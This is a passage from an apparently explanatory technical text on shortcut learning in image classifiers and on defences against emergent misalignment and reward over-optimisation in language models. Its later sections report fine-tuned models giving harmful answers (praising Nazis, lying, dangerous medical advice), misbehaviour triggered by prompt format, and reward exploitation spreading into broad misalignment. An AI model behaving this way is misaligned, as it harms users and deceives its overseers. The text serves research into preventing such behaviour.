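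The example of 100 images with unique details shows why weighting can fail. Logistic regression on these images converges to the max-margin classifier, which must give every image a margin of at least 1. Multiplying the loss on the five exceptions by ten does not change this requirement, so in the large-scale version the weights remain 0.181 on x and 0.709 on s.

Suppose the model cannot use the details. If the five exceptions count for half of the total loss, s no longer correlates with the label, and its starting gradient is zero at either scale. With this weighting, squared loss and an L2 penalty at λ = 1 give model weights of (0.5, 0). Without it, the same loss and penalty give (0.181, 0.709) in the large-scale version. The group weights remove the shortcut's gradient signal, and regularisation keeps the model from memorising the exceptions.

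Regularisation does not limit memorisation equally in every group. In the Waterbirds network trained with group DRO and a strong L2 penalty, accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower on new images than on training images in the smallest group, but 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tunable constant. A group one-hundredth the size of another gets an addition ten times as large, so training puts more weight on lowering its loss.

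### Larger networks

If memorisation lets a network keep a shortcut, larger networks should do worse when every group has the same total weight in the loss. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. On CelebA, they varied the width of a ten-layer convolutional network from 1 to 96. The narrowest network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4 per cent on new images. Worst-group accuracy fell below 40 per cent in networks wide enough to fit all the training images, although their average accuracy was higher.

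On Waterbirds, they passed the photographs through a fixed, pretrained network, converted its output into 1 to 10,000 random features, and fitted a logistic classifier. With group weights, worst-group accuracy peaked at 73.4 per cent with 90 features, and no classifier that fitted every training image exceeded 57.6 per cent. Without group weights, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size, so a small model did not protect the worst group by itself.

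Their explanation is that a large model tends towards the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. In a simulation that illustrates this, each of 3,000 examples had 100 core numbers with noise of variance 100 and 100 spurious numbers with noise of variance 1, and the spurious attribute matched the label in 90 per cent of examples. Averaging the core numbers leaves noise of variance 1, so a classifier that uses only this average gets about 16 per cent of the examples wrong, or 476 of the 3,000. A classifier that uses only the spurious numbers misclassifies only the 300 examples in which the attribute does not match the label. A model that must fit every training example therefore has fewer to memorise if it uses the shortcut.

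The simulations support this account. Large models did worse than small ones on the worst group only when the shortcut was common enough and informative enough relative to the core feature. When the researchers replaced the spurious numbers with pure noise, or made the four groups equal in size, a large model did best on the worst group.

The explanation also points to a remedy, which is to discard examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. The shortcut then stops being useful, because a model that relied on it would have to memorise half of the remaining examples. On Waterbirds this keeps 56 images per group, or 224 of the original 4,795. Large models trained on such subsets, with less than 5 per cent of the data, performed about as well as small models trained on all of it, both on average and in the worst group.

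In the 100-image example, keeping only the five exceptions and five of the other images changes the max-margin weights in the large-scale version from (0.181, 0.709) to (0.09, 0). The model still memorises the ten training images to reach its margins, but it classifies every new image by x. Discarding images works here where weighting failed because the model no longer has to fit 90 images that the shortcut classifies easily. However, it also leaves the model with far less data from which to learn a noisy or complicated core feature.

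### Retraining the last layer

In 2023, Kirichenko and colleagues introduced another remedy, deep feature reweighting (DFR), which trains a network in the ordinary way and then retrains its last layer on a set with equally many examples from each group. The method assumes that the earlier layers have learned the core feature but the last layer gives it too little weight. Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments support this assumption, since training the last layer on clean images removed most of the extra error that shortcuts caused. Holstege and colleagues describe retraining the last layer as remarkably effective but sometimes insufficient.

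The published successes mostly come from datasets with hundreds of examples in the rare groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested several methods with far less data. They used five image datasets, four of them in two versions, which gave nine tests:

- In Squares, the label depends on the brightness of a small square and the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
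- Two tasks use CelebA. One is to recognise a smile, with the opacity of an added watermark as the shortcut, and the other is to recognise blond hair, with gender as the shortcut.
- Camelyon17 contains images of tissue with or without cancer, and the colour reveals which of two hospitals made the image.
- In a dataset of ovarian follicles, the label is the stage of growth and the shortcut is the follicle's size.

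Each training set except the follicles had 800 images, with 8 in each rare group. The researchers first trained an 18-layer convolutional network from random weights, then tried to correct it. On the symmetric version of Squares, where the shortcut matched the label in 98 per cent of images, the uncorrected network classified all its training images correctly but only 1.8 per cent of new images in the group where it did worst.

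Besides DFR and group DRO, they tested two methods that first find the direction in a hidden layer that corresponds to the shortcut. P-ClArC adds a layer that removes this direction, which is an architectural restriction. RR-ClArC penalises the output's sensitivity to this direction. The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), alters each image until the network changes its prediction. If a teacher judges that the true class has not changed, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. The table shows accuracies averaged over the nine tests.

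| Method | Needs group labels | Mean accuracy over the four groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | No | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | Yes | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | Yes | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | Yes | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | No, but needs a teacher | 84.1% | 63.4% |

The penalty, RR-ClArC, did better on average than the restriction, P-ClArC, but was less reliable. P-ClArC improved the mean accuracy over groups in all nine tests, while RR-ClArC failed on one version of Camelyon17. A hidden direction is a less exact target than an input, so removing it can also remove part of the core feature and leave part of the shortcut in other directions. CFKD's lead should be treated with some caution, because Bender helped to develop the method and the teacher in these tests was a network trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD information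 that the other methods lacked.

DFR did poorly partly because of how Delzer and Bender applied it. They retrained the last layer on images from the original training set, because holding out separate images would have reduced the already scarce training data. In most tests, the network already classified all 32 retraining images correctly, so the loss was near zero and the last layer hardly changed. On the follicles, the retraining set had 93 images per group, and the network initially classified only 81.6 per cent of them correctly. DFR raised worst-group accuracy in that test from 48.1 to 70.8 per cent, the best result of any method.

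Delzer and Bender also suggest that the last layer may be the wrong place to correct simple features such as brightness, but their own results count against this. CFKD also retrained only the last layer, yet on symmetric Squares it reached a mean accuracy over groups of 94.5 per cent, compared with 52.1 per cent for DFR. The earlier layers must have contained enough information about the core feature, so the shortage of suitable images is the more likely cause of DFR's failure.

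The shortage of images also made it hard to choose settings. Each rare group had two validation images, so accuracy in it could only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Small differences between the methods in the table therefore mean little.

### Finding the groups

Most of these methods need someone to identify the shortcut and label the groups. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain the labels with SpRAy, a method that computes which parts of each image influenced the network and clusters images with similar patterns of influence. SpRAy labelled the groups in Squares almost perfectly, but on the watermark task only 20 per cent of the images it assigned to one rare group belonged there. In four of the nine tests, its labels were too poor to use.

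SpRAy sometimes found other spurious patterns instead. On the hair-colour task, it often grouped photographs by background colour rather than gender. On Camelyon17, it picked out a black bar that appeared in a few images, all of healthy tissue. Finding such patterns may help engineers looking for unknown shortcuts, but group DRO and DFR need accurate labels for a particular shortcut. Results were generally worse with SpRAy's labels than with the true labels, and RR-ClArC lost more than 10 percentage points of mean accuracy in two tests.

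Some methods use the network's mistakes in place of group labels. Just Train Twice, for example, first trains a weaker model, then gives extra weight to the images it misclassifies, which are likely to be exceptions to the shortcut. Holstege and colleagues point out that such methods often still need group labels in the validation set to choose their settings. Whitening doesn't need group labels for training or validation.

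### Large learning rates

A large learning rate may be the simplest defence that requires no group labels during training. Barsbey and colleagues compared it with other settings and penalties on an 18-layer convolutional network, using three image datasets that contain shortcuts. In Colored MNIST, the colour of a digit usually matches its label. Double MNIST shows two digits, and the brighter one is the shortcut. MNIST-CIFAR joins a photograph to a digit, and the digit is the shortcut. The shortcut was wrong in 2.5 per cent of training images in the first two datasets and 10 per cent in the third.

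The comparison included focal loss, which emphasises images the model classifies poorly, and ASAM, which favours solutions where small changes to the model's weights barely raise the loss. The table gives each method's best accuracy across its settings, measured on new images where the shortcut was unrelated to the label.

| Method varied | Colored MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Double MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
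| Learning rate | 92.2% | 47.5% | 96.4% |
| L2 penalty | 89.7% | 47.1% | 97.1% |
| L1 penalty | 90.3% | 46.1% | 95.9% |
| Batch size | 90.3% | 46.2% | 96.6% |
| Momentum | 91.2% | 46.4% | 95.7% |
| Focal loss | 91.8% | 40.4% | 95.9% |
| ASAM | 91.0% | 34.1% | 95.8% |
| Large learning rate with L2 penalty | 94.3% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

At their worst settings, the individual methods scored 68 to 73 per cent on Colored MNIST, 24 to 26 per cent on MNIST-CIFAR and 85 to 88 per cent on Double MNIST. Tuning a method well therefore mattered more than the choice of method, except for focal loss and ASAM on MNIST-CIFAR. Combining a large learning rate with an L2 penalty worked best on all three datasets. Barsbey and colleagues argue for large learning rates because these also produced networks that stayed accurate after many neurons were removed. They did not test dropout or early stopping.

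These are the best results, selected after the fact. An engineer who chose the settings using validation images that contain the shortcut might do worse. Barsbey and colleagues increased the learning rate until training became unstable. An engineer could follow a similar rule without group labels, though the largest stable rate is not always the best.

The success of the L2 penalty seems to contradict the ridge calculations, in which the penalty often increased reliance on the shortcut. The network's batch normalisation may explain the difference, because van Laarhoven's analysis implies that more weight decay raises the effective learning rate in such networks. The L2 penalty and the large learning rate may therefore have worked partly in the same way, although the comparison did not test this.

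Barsbey and colleagues propose that large learning rates counter shortcuts by making the network confidently wrong about the images where the shortcut fails. Suppose a network relies on a shortcut that fails for 2.5 per cent of images, and all its margins have size 1. These exceptions contribute about 10 per cent of the total logistic loss. If the weights grow until the margins have size 5, the exceptions contribute about 95 per cent, because the loss on the other images has almost vanished. Large steps make the weights grow quickly, before the network has memorised the exceptions, so the exceptions dominate the next updates. The effect is similar to that of group weights.

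In the experiments, networks did better on new images when the exceptions had at some point in training made up a larger share of the loss. This correlation does not prove the mechanism, and Barsbey and colleagues say their account is far from complete. The early steps seem to matter most. On ordinary CIFAR-10, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 after the first 1,000 steps preserved almost all the benefit.

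### Architecture and pretraining

The learning rate also complicates comparisons between architectures. On Double MNIST, Barsbey and colleagues found these ranges of accuracy as they varied it:

| Architecture | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| Plain convolutional network | 84.0% | 94.6% |
| ResNet18 | 85.4% | 95.6% |
| ResNet50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
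| Wide ResNet-101 | 43.1% | 96.1% |

At a badly chosen learning rate, the two largest networks appear far more vulnerable to the shortcut than ResNet18, but at a good one they do slightly better than it. The earlier finding that larger networks rely more on shortcuts may therefore reflect the learning rate as well as size. That finding also came from training with group weights, which Barsbey and colleagues did not use. Architecture still mattered, because the fully connected network did much worse than the convolutional ones even at its best learning rate.

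Pretraining on a large dataset did not remove the problem. Barsbey and colleagues took a Swin Transformer, an image model pretrained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on CelebA with gender as the label and hair colour as the shortcut. Its worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9 to 48.2 per cent depending on the learning rate. These figures are not comparable with the CelebA results for group DRO, which used hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut.

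## Tests on language models: fine-tuning and reward optimisation

Fine-tuning a language model on a few thousand bad examples can make it misbehave on subjects the examples never mention. A penalty strong enough to prevent most of this in standard tests also blocks some of the learning the fine-tuning was for. Limiting the size of the update offers little protection, because the harmful change is simple enough to fit into a very small update. Engineers use a similar penalty when training optimises a learned reward, but it can fail if the reward model occasionally makes very large errors.

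### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers containing hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice among the results. This spread from narrow bad examples to broad bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment.

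The insecure code is a consistent corrupted pattern, like the huskies labelled as wolves. The examples fit both a narrow rule, to write insecure code when asked for code, and a broad rule, to act maliciously in general. Both rules produce the same answers on the training data, so they have the same training loss.

The effect depends on the model and the data. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters separately on insecure code and on secure code. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were significantly more misaligned after the insecure code in both training runs. All 12 became misaligned when fine-tuned on reckless medical advice instead. Medical advice is closer to the test questions, many of which concern harm to people.

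Superficial properties of the data also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. When response lengths were equalised, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

### Why training finds the broad rule

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, summarise an explanation that Soligo and colleagues published the same year. In their account, general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights than misalignment on one subject, and is more stable. Gradient descent tends to reach solutions near its starting point, so it finds general misalignment first.

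The running example behaves the same way if x and s are perfectly correlated, so that every pair of weights that sum to 1 fits the data. In the large-scale version, gradient descent from zero ends at (0.04, 0.96), because that pair has the smallest sum of squared raw weights. The enlarged s corresponds to the broad rule and x to the narrow one.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), also suggests that the original model already contains much of what the broad rule needs. The researchers could use a model's activations on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules to steer training towards another solution, but no strong run had better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

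Soligo and colleagues found that a penalty on departures from the original model suppressed the broad rule, but that misalignment spread again after a little training without the penalty. We would expect this from the earlier one-weight comparison of penalties and limits, where the weight moves again once the penalty is gone. So a company that protects a model with such a penalty cannot assume the protection will last if a customer later fine-tunes the model.

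### Five defences during fine-tuning

Kaczér and colleagues looked for defences that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models. They used Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters and four datasets of subtly bad answers. The datasets covered insecure code and harmful legal, medical and security advice. Each training run used 5,400 examples.

A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers to 24 general questions for alignment and coherence. The researchers also asked 30 held-out questions on each dataset's subject. They wanted the model to keep giving bad answers to these, since a defence that blocks even the behaviour in the training data may also block useful learning. The table shows their 7-billion-parameter results, averaged over the four datasets.

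| Defence | Misaligned answers, general questions | Incoherent answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, training subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Feature-distance penalty | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Random benign examples (5%) | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
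| Selected benign examples (5%) | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The KL penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the fine-tuned model's probabilities for the next token are from the original model's. If p is the new probability of each token and p₀ the original one, the usual definition is

KL = Σ p log(p/p₀)

The sum runs over all possible tokens and is zero only when the two models agree. Kaczér and colleagues say in their discussion that this penalty reduced misalignment by about 95 per cent, but their figures for the four datasets average 91.5 per cent, compared with 96.6 per cent for preventive steering and 94.3 per cent for selected benign examples.

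They also varied the penalty's strength. The averages below include a second run on the legal data at λ = 0.1, so that row differs slightly from the first table.

| λ | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, training subject |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 2.3% |

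None of these strengths removed the broad behaviour while leaving the narrow behaviour intact. The right strength also depended on the data. At λ = 0.01, the penalty cut general misalignment by 73 per cent for insecure code but by only 7 per cent for legal advice, where misalignment was much stronger to begin with.

The feature-distance penalty uses the squared distance between the two models' activations at every fifth layer, instead of comparing their probabilities. It had almost no effect at any coefficient from 0.01 to 1. Kaczér and colleagues did not try larger coefficients, so the penalty may have been too weak.

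Preventive steering, a method from the 2025 paper *Persona Vectors*, adds a multiple of a vector that corresponds to evil behaviour to a model's activations during fine-tuning, but not afterwards. Researchers calculate the vector by averaging the activations for answers the model gives when instructed to be evil, then subtracting the average for answers it gives when instructed to be helpful. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), with the vector added, the model does not have to shift in that direction to fit the data.

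Steering thus removes the gradient signal that a penalty would oppose. We can reproduce this in the running example with a noisy measurement of x, where full training puts a weight of 0.652 on s. If we add 0.652s to the output during training, the model's own weight on s ends at zero, so the model does not rely on s once we remove the extra term. But if we add too much, such as s with a weight of 1, the model learns a weight of −0.348 to compensate, and the finished model relies on s in the wrong direction.

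Inoculation prompting applies a similar principle through the model's instructions. During fine-tuning, these read "You are an evil, malicious assistant", which provides an explanation for the bad answers other than the model's own character. The instruction is left out after training. The method removed less than half of the misalignment in the smaller model but about 85 per cent in the larger one.

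The last defence mixes benign examples into the training data, so it changes the data and leaves the loss function alone. Random examples reduced misalignment well, but large numbers of them damaged coherence. When they amounted to 20 per cent of the original data, about 30 per cent of the general answers were incoherent. Kaczér and colleagues therefore scored each candidate example by

(L_mis − L_al)/(L_al + ε)

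where L_al is the aligned model's average loss on the example, L_mis is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models, and ε is a small constant. A high score means that the example is easy for the aligned model and hard for the misaligned ones. They also removed refusals, which had made answers to ordinary questions less coherent. With 20 per cent of selected examples, 0.5 per cent of the general answers were misaligned and 13 per cent were incoherent.

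On the 32-billion-parameter model, general misalignment was 30.3 per cent without a defence and 0.6 per cent with preventive steering. However, steering also cut misaligned answers on the training subjects from 44.4 to 13.1 per cent. Selected benign examples had to make up a larger share of the data than before. General misalignment was 4.5 per cent when they made up 5 per cent of the data and 0.8 per cent when they made up 20 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences between defences may be due to chance.

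### Effects on harmless tasks

A defence that a company applies to all fine-tuning must also let customers teach the model harmless skills. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with arithmetic in which some symbols had new meanings. In one version, plus and times swapped meanings, so "4 + 2" equalled 8. They also used questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers.

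| Model | Ordinary arithmetic | Arithmetic with new meanings (three versions) | Faroese questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 40.8% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.0% | 30–38% | 41.6% |
| With KL penalty | 48.2% | 0–1% | 44.6% |
| With preventive steering | 36.8% | 32–39% | 48.8% |
| With selected benign examples | 37.1% | 33–38% | 40.3% |

The KL penalty completely blocked the new arithmetic but slightly helped with Faroese. The original model's confidence may explain the difference. If it gave one answer a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, and fine-tuning swapped them, the divergence would be 4.5. If it gave each answer 0.5, moving to 0.99 and 0.01 would produce a divergence of only 0.64. The penalty would therefore be much larger for reversing a confident arithmetic answer than for shifting probability between two equally likely answers.

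The size of the penalty alone does not explain such a complete failure. At λ = 0.1, the swap adds 0.45 to the loss through the penalty, but raising the probability of the new answer from 0.01 to 0.99 lowers the ordinary loss by 4.6, so learning the task still reduces the total loss. Ordinary fine-tuning also taught the task only partly, so the penalty may have slowed training enough that the model never began to learn it. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how often the penalty would interfere with real tasks.

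### Misalignment that depends on the prompt

Benign examples and inoculation prompting seem to work partly because of the questions researchers use to test the models. Dubiński and colleagues used prompts that resembled the bad training data and found misalignment that the standard questions had missed.

In one experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes. A fifth of the recipes were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the prompt "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" was changed to mention a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned. For a question about making money in the maritime industry, 4.3 per cent were misaligned.

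They then mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions. They also asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the context look like programming. The rate of misaligned answers rose to 22.3 per cent for a model trained on 20 per cent insecure code and 25 per cent for one trained on 90 per cent. The corresponding rates for GPT-4.1 were higher, at 31.2 and 43.3 per cent.

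Benign examples can have this effect because a model can fit the whole mixture by following a third rule, acting maliciously when the prompt looks like the bad data and helpfully otherwise. Benign examples raise the loss of a model that is malicious everywhere, but not of one that follows this conditional rule. Such a model uses the format of the prompt as a shortcut for deciding how to behave. Adding the benign data afterwards did not solve the problem either. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations could pass the standard tests and still misbehave in a programming context.

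Inoculation prompting has the same weakness. The inoculation prompt brought the misalignment back, and so did harmless prompts of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller when the training answers came from the model itself or included its reasoning, but did not disappear. Even so, Dubiński and colleagues think these defences may be worth using, since they often remove misalignment in ordinary contexts and lower its rate in other contexts.

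Kaczér and colleagues did not test prompts of this kind, so their figures probably overstate the protection from benign examples and inoculation prompting. A later study, *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), added the model's answers to prompts from a dataset about claims of consciousness to the training data. These answers generally worked better than benign instructions or inoculation prompting. Combining them with inoculation prompting also reduced misalignment under prompts similar to the inoculation prompt. The comparison did not account for the extra training data, which made the dataset 50 per cent larger at the largest dose.

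### Early stopping and smaller steps

If a model learns the narrow task before the broad rule, stopping training in between will prevent the misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model every five steps during 40 steps of training on insecure code. They looked for the latest saved version that was not significantly more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, this version had learned 93 per cent of the task on average. For one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, that version was from step 8.

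Early stopping failed to prevent misalignment on medical advice without losing too much of the skill. Misalignment appeared after the model had made an average of 38.6 per cent of its progress on the task, and no run avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill. This agrees with the earlier results for linear regression, where early stopping works only if the unwanted pattern has the weaker gradient signal. Early stopping protected truthfulness better. In four of the six medical runs where the model became less truthful about other subjects, an earlier version was still truthful and had at least 90 per cent of the skill.

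Zhang and colleagues found no better-aligned solution at the same training loss. The results are compatible with that finding because early stopping accepts a slightly higher loss. Choosing when to stop also requires a test for broad misalignment, and a test that uses only standard questions may miss the conditional behaviour that Dubiński and colleagues found. A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real.

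OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not give Schreiber and Goldstein access to the intermediate versions of GPT-4o that they needed, so they reduced the learning rate to 3 per cent of its default. This removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the task performance. Taking smaller steps over the same data has partly the same effect as stopping training earlier. The image classifiers in the previous section did better with large steps, which gave more influence to the few exceptions to the shortcut, but a dataset made up entirely of insecure code has no such exceptions.

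### Penalties on chosen directions

The KL penalty restrains every change to the model's answers on the training data. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a sparse autoencoder to develop a more selective penalty, which restrains only the internal features that cause misalignment. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

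They first compared the original Llama-3.1-8B with a version that fine-tuning on bad financial advice had made misaligned, and noted which features had changed most. They then tested whether strengthening a feature made the original model misbehave, and whether reversing the change repaired the misaligned one. They kept the 20 features with the most reliable effects. For a feature whose activation rises with misalignment, the penalty is

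λ × max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's activation in the model being trained and z₀ its activation in the original model. The penalty is zero unless training pushes the feature in the harmful direction. For features that weaken with misalignment, the signs are reversed.

Without the penalty, fine-tuning on bad financial advice produced misaligned answers to 40 per cent of the general test questions. A λ of 1,000 reduced this to 21 per cent and a λ of 100,000 to 2.8 per cent, but at the higher setting 12 per cent of answers were incoherent. Freezing all layers above the penalised one avoided most of the incoherence while keeping misalignment near 3 per cent. The same 20 features also worked on other subjects. On average over six datasets, a λ of 13,000 cut misalignment by 93 per cent. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the training task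 fell by 4.1 per cent.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared their selective penalty with the KL penalty, inoculation prompting and preventive steering. At similar performance on the training task, it prevented more misalignment than any of the others. Its success depended on choosing the right features, since penalising random ones gave little or no protection.

When training continued for several passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even at high values of λ. It also returned when the researchers froze the later layers, so changes in those layers could not be the only cause. When they searched the penalised layer again, they found new features that could control misalignment. Penalising both the old and new features kept misalignment lower. Training still rewarded the broad rule, and the original penalty had blocked only some of the ways to represent it.

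### Low-rank adapters and concept ablation

Most of these experiments already include an architectural restriction. Engineers often train a low-rank adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each of the model's large weight matrices, instead of changing the large matrices freely. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning can change about 16.8 million weights. A rank-32 adapter, which Kaczér and colleagues used, has 262,144 weights, and a rank-1 adapter has 8,192.

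A rank-1 adapter takes an activation h and adds

b × (a · h)

where a and b are lists of numbers that training adjusts. The output can change only along the single direction b. This is a severe restriction, but Kaczér and colleagues report that other researchers induced emergent misalignment with rank-1 adapters in a few layers, in models with as few as half a billion parameters.

Limiting an adapter's rank is the wrong restriction for preventing broad misbehaviour. If one direction in the activations is enough to make a model behave maliciously, a rank-1 adapter can represent the broad rule. The narrow rule may need more capacity, because the model also has to recognise the subject on which to misbehave. A tighter limit could then make the model more likely to learn the broad rule. Similarly, when total weight was limited in the running example, the model put all the weight it was allowed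 on the enlarged shortcut.

Concept ablation fine-tuning restricts particular directions instead. During training, it removes the component of each activation along a chosen direction u of length 1:

h ← h − (u · h)u

Changing that component no longer affects the output, so the component receives no gradient through the edited layer, even if using it would fit the data well. In the running example, ablating s during training leaves its weight at zero, as deleting s would. When s is restored after training, the model has not learned to use it. A pretrained language model's weights do not start at zero, so it can keep any reliance it already had on the direction.

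This method needs no labels for the concept, unlike the linear concept erasure described earlier, but someone has to decide which directions to remove. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Casademunt and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models in 2025, with a better trade-off against task performance than early stopping. Each model needed its own sparse autoencoders, and people had to interpret their features. Ablation removes the gradient signal from the chosen directions, but the data still favour the broad rule. As with BLOCK-EM, the model may therefore learn that rule through other directions with longer training.

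### Errors in a learned reward

Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the answers in its data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model instead writes its own answers, and training reinforces those that score well. The scores come from a reward model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Any reward model makes mistakes, and RLHF makes the answers it overrates more likely. Reward-model over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising but the answers stop improving or get worse. *ODIN* (2024) names excessive length as the most common form in practice.

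The usual defence is again a KL penalty. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence from the original model. The best possible solution has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the original model's answers contains a trick that the reward model overrates by one point, and that all answers are otherwise equal. At β = 1, the share of answers with the trick rises to only 0.27 per cent, but at β = 0.1 it rises to 96 per cent. If the reward model overrates the trick by ten points, the share reaches 96 per cent even at β = 1. The penalty needed to hold the share at a given level grows in proportion to the error, as it did for the single weight under an L2 penalty. A real improvement worth the same number of points receives the same boost, so the penalty does not separate good answers from overrated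 ones.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimisation by using a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and training smaller reward models to imitate it. As a language model was trained against one of the smaller models, its score from that model kept rising, while its score from the large model rose and then fell. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the large model's score at a given divergence from the original language model. Its effect was similar to that of early stopping.

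In theory, how well the penalty works depends on how rare extreme errors in the reward are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the reward as the true usefulness of an answer plus an error. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that large ones are exponentially rare, weakening the penalty can make the best solution arbitrarily useful. If they are heavy-tailed, some models can get an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model.

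For example, suppose the probability of an error larger than t is 1/t². Then one in a trillion of the original model's answers has an error above a million. A new model could give such answers 0.1 per cent of the time and otherwise behave like the original. Its average reward would rise by at least 1,000, but its divergence from the original would be only about 0.02. Its usefulness would barely change, because the other 99.9 per cent of its answers would come from the original model's distribution. If the probability of an error larger than t were e^(−t), the same strategy would produce a divergence of about 1,000, and the penalty would grow as fast as the reward.

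Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models, and the results were consistent with light-tailed errors. They warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors, since heavy-tailed distributions are common elsewhere. Engineers can also cap the reward. With a cap of ten points above the average, the strategy in the example would gain at most 0.01. A cap limits the effect of rare, enormous errors but does not correct moderate ones, such as consistently overrating long answers.

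The penalty can also hold back useful learning under reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to solve school mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers and the right format. Without a penalty, its accuracy rose from 66.3 to 90.7 per cent. With a penalty, it ended at 87.7 per cent for β = 0.1, 78.3 per cent for β = 0.3 and 61.3 per cent for β = 1, the last of these below where it started. With preventive steering, at the strength that had worked best in ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy fell to 38.3 per cent. A model that learns from its own answers must get some right, and steering it towards evil behaviour made correct answers rare during training. Inoculation prompting and benign examples did not hold back learning.

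### Separate scores for length and quality

Engineers can instead change the reward model's structure to remove a known error before training the language model. *ODIN* gives the reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality. Both learn from the same human preferences, with a loss designed to separate the two signals. Engineers then discard the length score and train the language model on the quality score alone. If the separation is complete, a longer answer gets no extra reward for its length, however strongly training optimises the reward.

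In the experiments, this gave a better trade-off between quality and length than earlier methods, such as capping the reward or subtracting a length penalty, even when those methods had a larger tuning budget. The advantage held under two reinforcement learning algorithms.

As with deleting an input, someone has to identify the error first, and the quality score can still reward a proxy for length, such as many headings. Separating the scores too strictly can also cause errors. Longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more of what the user needs. A quality score uncorrelated with length would have to mark long answers down to cancel that advantage, much as linear erasure subtracted part of the core feature in the running example.

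Errors in the reward can also lead to emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues in which learning to exploit flaws in a reward made models broadly misaligned, even though the training examples contained nothing harmful. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in its own reinforcement learning, telling the model that exploiting the reward is allowed so that doing so need not imply a malicious character. Dubiński and colleagues' tests of on-policy training suggest that some misalignment would remain under prompts resembling the inoculation prompt, though they used ordinary fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.
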